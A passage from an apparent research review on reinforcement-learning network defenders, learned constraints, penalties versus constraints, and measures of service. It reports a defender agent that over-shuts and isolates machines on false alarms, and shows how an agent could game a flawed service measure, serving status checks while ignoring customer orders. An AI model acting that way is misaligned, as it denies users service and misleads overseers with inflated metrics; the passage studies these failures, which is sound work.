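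An outside party had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each step, the penalty for a compromised machine was the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The penalty for a machine that the defender had turned off was its availability rating, and the penalty for a blocked machine was half that rating.

The researchers prepared the agents for the range by varying the network's layout and the attacker's strategy and entry point during training, according to a companion paper, *The MAL Simulator* (2026). One agent trained with perfectly reliable alerts, and another with 1% false alarms and 1% missed attacks. For comparison, the researchers also tested a simple rule that acted on every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people experienced in analysing logs. The table shows average costs with the simulated workers present.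 The narrow attack headed straight for a payroll server, while the broad attack explored many machines.

| Defender | Narrow attack: compromises | Narrow attack: lost availability | Narrow attack: total | Broad attack: compromises | Broad attack: lost availability | Broad attack: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
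| Trained with perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Trained with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The agent trained with perfect alerts limited compromises better than any other automated defender in both attacks, but it had the worst total cost. In the narrow attack, it halved the cost of compromises but lost about 8 units of availability for every unit of harm it prevented.

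This is stronger evidence of a shutdown-as-solution failure than the earlier network-defence studies. The agent reduced compromises by turning off and isolating machines, but by the network's own cost function it did worse than the agent trained with false alarms in both attacks, and worse even than doing nothing.

The objective included service and kept the same form and numbers on the range, so a missing term can't explain why the policy failed there. In training, every alert pointed to a real attack, and cutting off the machine was often worth the lost service. On the range, ordinary office work also set off alerts. Without the simulated workers, the same agent lost only 5,491 units of availability in the narrow attack, less than half as much as with them.

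Practising with false alarms helped. The agent that did so lost 0.7 units of availability for each unit of harm it prevented in the broad attack, which made it worth using there, but it lost 3.4 in the narrow attack, which was too much. The people did far better in the broad attack because they ignored most false alerts, but only two of them faced it.

The range was also a single network. In some runs, the researchers removed up to three machines to vary its layout, which did not significantly change any defender's score. This was a mild test of new layouts because the narrow attack never targeted those machines.

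Du and Kiekintveld train their defender on the network it will protect, so it doesn't have to transfer to a new environment. The agent learns a model of the network and does most of its practice inside that model, which reduces the training time it needs on the network itself. After three days of training on eight virtual machines with simulated users, its total loss was about half that of two standard algorithms. The loss includes a penalty for disconnecting users, but the main comparison doesn't separate that penalty from attack damage. The agent would probably need new training for a different network, and its mistakes during that training would affect the network's users.

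### Constraints learned from experts

A designer who can't state a limit may be able to learn it from people who already respect it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define this area of research as inferring the constraints that experts follow from records of their behaviour. The usual method is to look for high-reward actions that the experts could have taken but didn't. If every delivery driver goes around a field even though driving across it is shorter, the field is probably off limits.

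Several studies reuse such constraints on new tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) looks for one constraint that explains how experts behave across several tasks. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a robot learned from demonstrations how to carry objects safely, then did so with a T-shaped object that the demonstrations had not included. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules about the order and timing of events and trains new policies to follow them in unfamiliar versions of four simulated tasks, including wiping a surface and fitting a peg into a hole. These results support reusing a constraint within a family of similar tasks.

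Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that this kind of learning has a built-in limit. Experts avoid accidents and every situation from which they could no longer prevent one, so their demonstrations look the same whether the rule is "don't hit the wall" or "don't get into a position where you will hit the wall". Under idealized conditions, the method learns the broader rule, which depends on what the expert's equipment can do.

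For example, a lorry travelling at 20 metres a second that slows by 4 metres a second each second needs 50 metres to stop. Its drivers will never be closer than that to a wall at that speed, so the learned constraint forbids being any closer. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 25 metres, but under the lorry's constraint it has to keep twice that distance.

Qadri and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a simulated vehicle avoiding a round obstacle. They learned constraints from about 200 demonstrations by an agile version of the vehicle and a less agile one, which had about half the control over speed and turning. The constraint learned from the less agile version forbade a larger region. The experiment compared these regions but didn't measure how much a vehicle loses by using the other's constraint.

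A constraint borrowed from another environment could cause a severe loss of service. It can be so broad that no policy satisfies it, and a robot that stops when it has no permitted action would then freeze. An automated network defender could also learn to be too cautious. Human operators who need an hour to contain an intrusion have to act at the first sign of one. A defender that learned from them might cut users off just as early, even though it could stop the same intrusion in seconds.

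The problem is smaller when a constraint learned from a very agile system is applied to a slower one. The constraint stays close to the real obstacle, and the slower system can work out its own safe distance during training. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning from several different systems and forbidding only what all of them avoided, but they leave this to future work.

### Penalties and constraints compared

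*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published comparison of two designs across environments. Both learn from expert behaviour. One stores what it learns as a correction to the reward, which works like a penalty. The other stores it as a separate cost with a limit, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

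A correction added to the reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a dangerous shortcut earns 5 points and the safe route earns 3. A correction of −3 lowers the shortcut to 2, and the agent takes the safe route. If the shortcut earns 10 points in the next environment, the same correction leaves it at 7, and the agent takes the shortcut. A constraint that forbids the shortcut works however many points the shortcut earns. But a constraint on a separate cost is harder to learn than a single reward that includes everything. The theoretical bound on the number of samples is larger for the separate cost by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

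Yue and colleagues prove that a transferred cost function keeps the agent safe wherever the dangerous parts of the two environments overlap, and their experiments support the theory. The environments must also be sufficiently similar for the new policy to be close to optimal. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a learned reward transfers efficiently to new tasks only if the method accounts for safety explicitly. However, Yue and colleagues note that most earlier studies tested learned constraints only in the environment where they had learned them.

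The best argument for constraints as a general design is that the requirement they set doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. Suppose a designer records each compromise on the first server as −100 instead of −10 and leaves w at 1. The hourly penalty becomes 10 in full mode, 2.2 in restricted mode and 1 when the server is off, so the agent switches it off. A cap of 0.05 compromises an hour still produces the same mixture of full and restricted mode.

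The same independence is also a drawback, because a cap on the second server keeps it off half the time whether an hour of service is worth 1 unit or 1,000. A constraint on harm can protect fully against harm in a new environment and still withdraw service that users need.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* counts lost service as a harm, so an agent can't satisfy the rule against harm by doing nothing. In its small simulated world, people ask an agent for water, and the agent can earn more by doing its own task. Giving someone poisoned water counts as a harm, and so does failing to answer a request in time.

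The paper compares three ways to enforce the rule. A veto, which removes unacceptable actions from the agent's choices, works no matter how much the agent could gain by breaking the rule. A fixed penalty works only if the possible gain has an upper limit and the penalty is large enough. Multiplying an action's value by its acceptability fails when the gain is large. For example, an action worth 100 with an acceptability of 0.2 scores 20, while a fully acceptable action worth 3 scores only 3.

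The veto also carries over to new people. It relies on 27 descriptions of a person's situation and the proposed action, and the same descriptions apply whether there are two people or a hundred. In the paper's experiments, agents with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the guarantee covers only a family of worlds specified in advance. It can fail if someone makes two requests at once or if the water can run out, because the descriptions omit these facts.

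No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared availability penalties, impact regularizers and constraints by how much service each preserves in a new environment. Yue and colleagues compared safety, and the water experiments used an environment small enough to check completely.

### Impact penalties in new settings

Impact regularizers ought to transfer to new environments more easily, because they don't need a list of everything worth protecting. One form of penalty reduced side effects in all four SafeLife tasks, which is evidence that the form transfers, but none of those tasks included a service that users could lose.

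The numerical settings in these designs are harder to reuse. Attainable utility preservation divides its penalty by what the agent could achieve after the baseline action, which Overman and Bayati call one natural choice of scale. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten therefore leaves the scaled penalty unchanged. But the division doesn't rescale the task reward, so if that reward becomes ten times larger, the penalty weight λ has to grow tenfold too.

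In Overman and Bayati's method, the designer sets a target rate of harm instead of choosing λ, and that target can be a real limit that applies to more than one system. But the designer still has to supply the baseline action and the goals or overseers used to measure impact, and either can be wrong for the next system.

### Every system needs its own measure of service

The strongest objection to calling any of these designs general is that someone has to define service for each system, and an agent can exploit a poor definition. Suppose one server only runs a shop, so the share of requests it answers is a fair measure of service. On a second server, 90% of requests are automatic status checks and 10% are customers' orders. This server also has an extra mode that answers the checks, ignores the orders and can't be compromised. By the first server's measure, that mode delivers 90% of full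 service at no risk.

All the designs that use this measure now fail. With an availability penalty, the agent chooses the new mode for any w below 50. With a service floor of 0.8, it can stay in that mode all the time. With a risk cap of 0.05, it spends 90% of its time in that mode and the rest in full mode. An impact regularizer with this measure of service as its auxiliary goal acts like the availability penalty. Customers lose all or nearly all of their service, while recorded service is at least 90%.

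A designer could count only orders, but would first have to know that orders are what matters on this server. No weight or limit can replace that local knowledge.

The cyber range had milder problems of the same kind. Nyberg and colleagues penalized the defender for lost availability as soon as it sent a command, but some commands never took effect, so the defender was penalized for outages that hadn't happened. At first, the simulated workers could also turn their machines back on, which undid the defence, so the researchers removed that ability. Each machine had an availability rating, but the ratings didn't measure whether the workers could finish their work.

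A procedure for measuring service may be easier to reuse than the measure itself. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes how the company evaluated the defender that moved out of PrimAITE. It set objectives for each type of network user and checked how well those users met them with no attack and no defender, during an attack, and after the defender's response. It also ran the defender with no attack. Any loss in that test comes from the defender alone, so the test would expose an agent that cuts people off in response to ordinary work. QinetiQ reports that the move revealed differences in how the two environments were set up and that more varied training could make the agent more robust. Its account includes no figures, so it doesn't show how much service the defender preserved.
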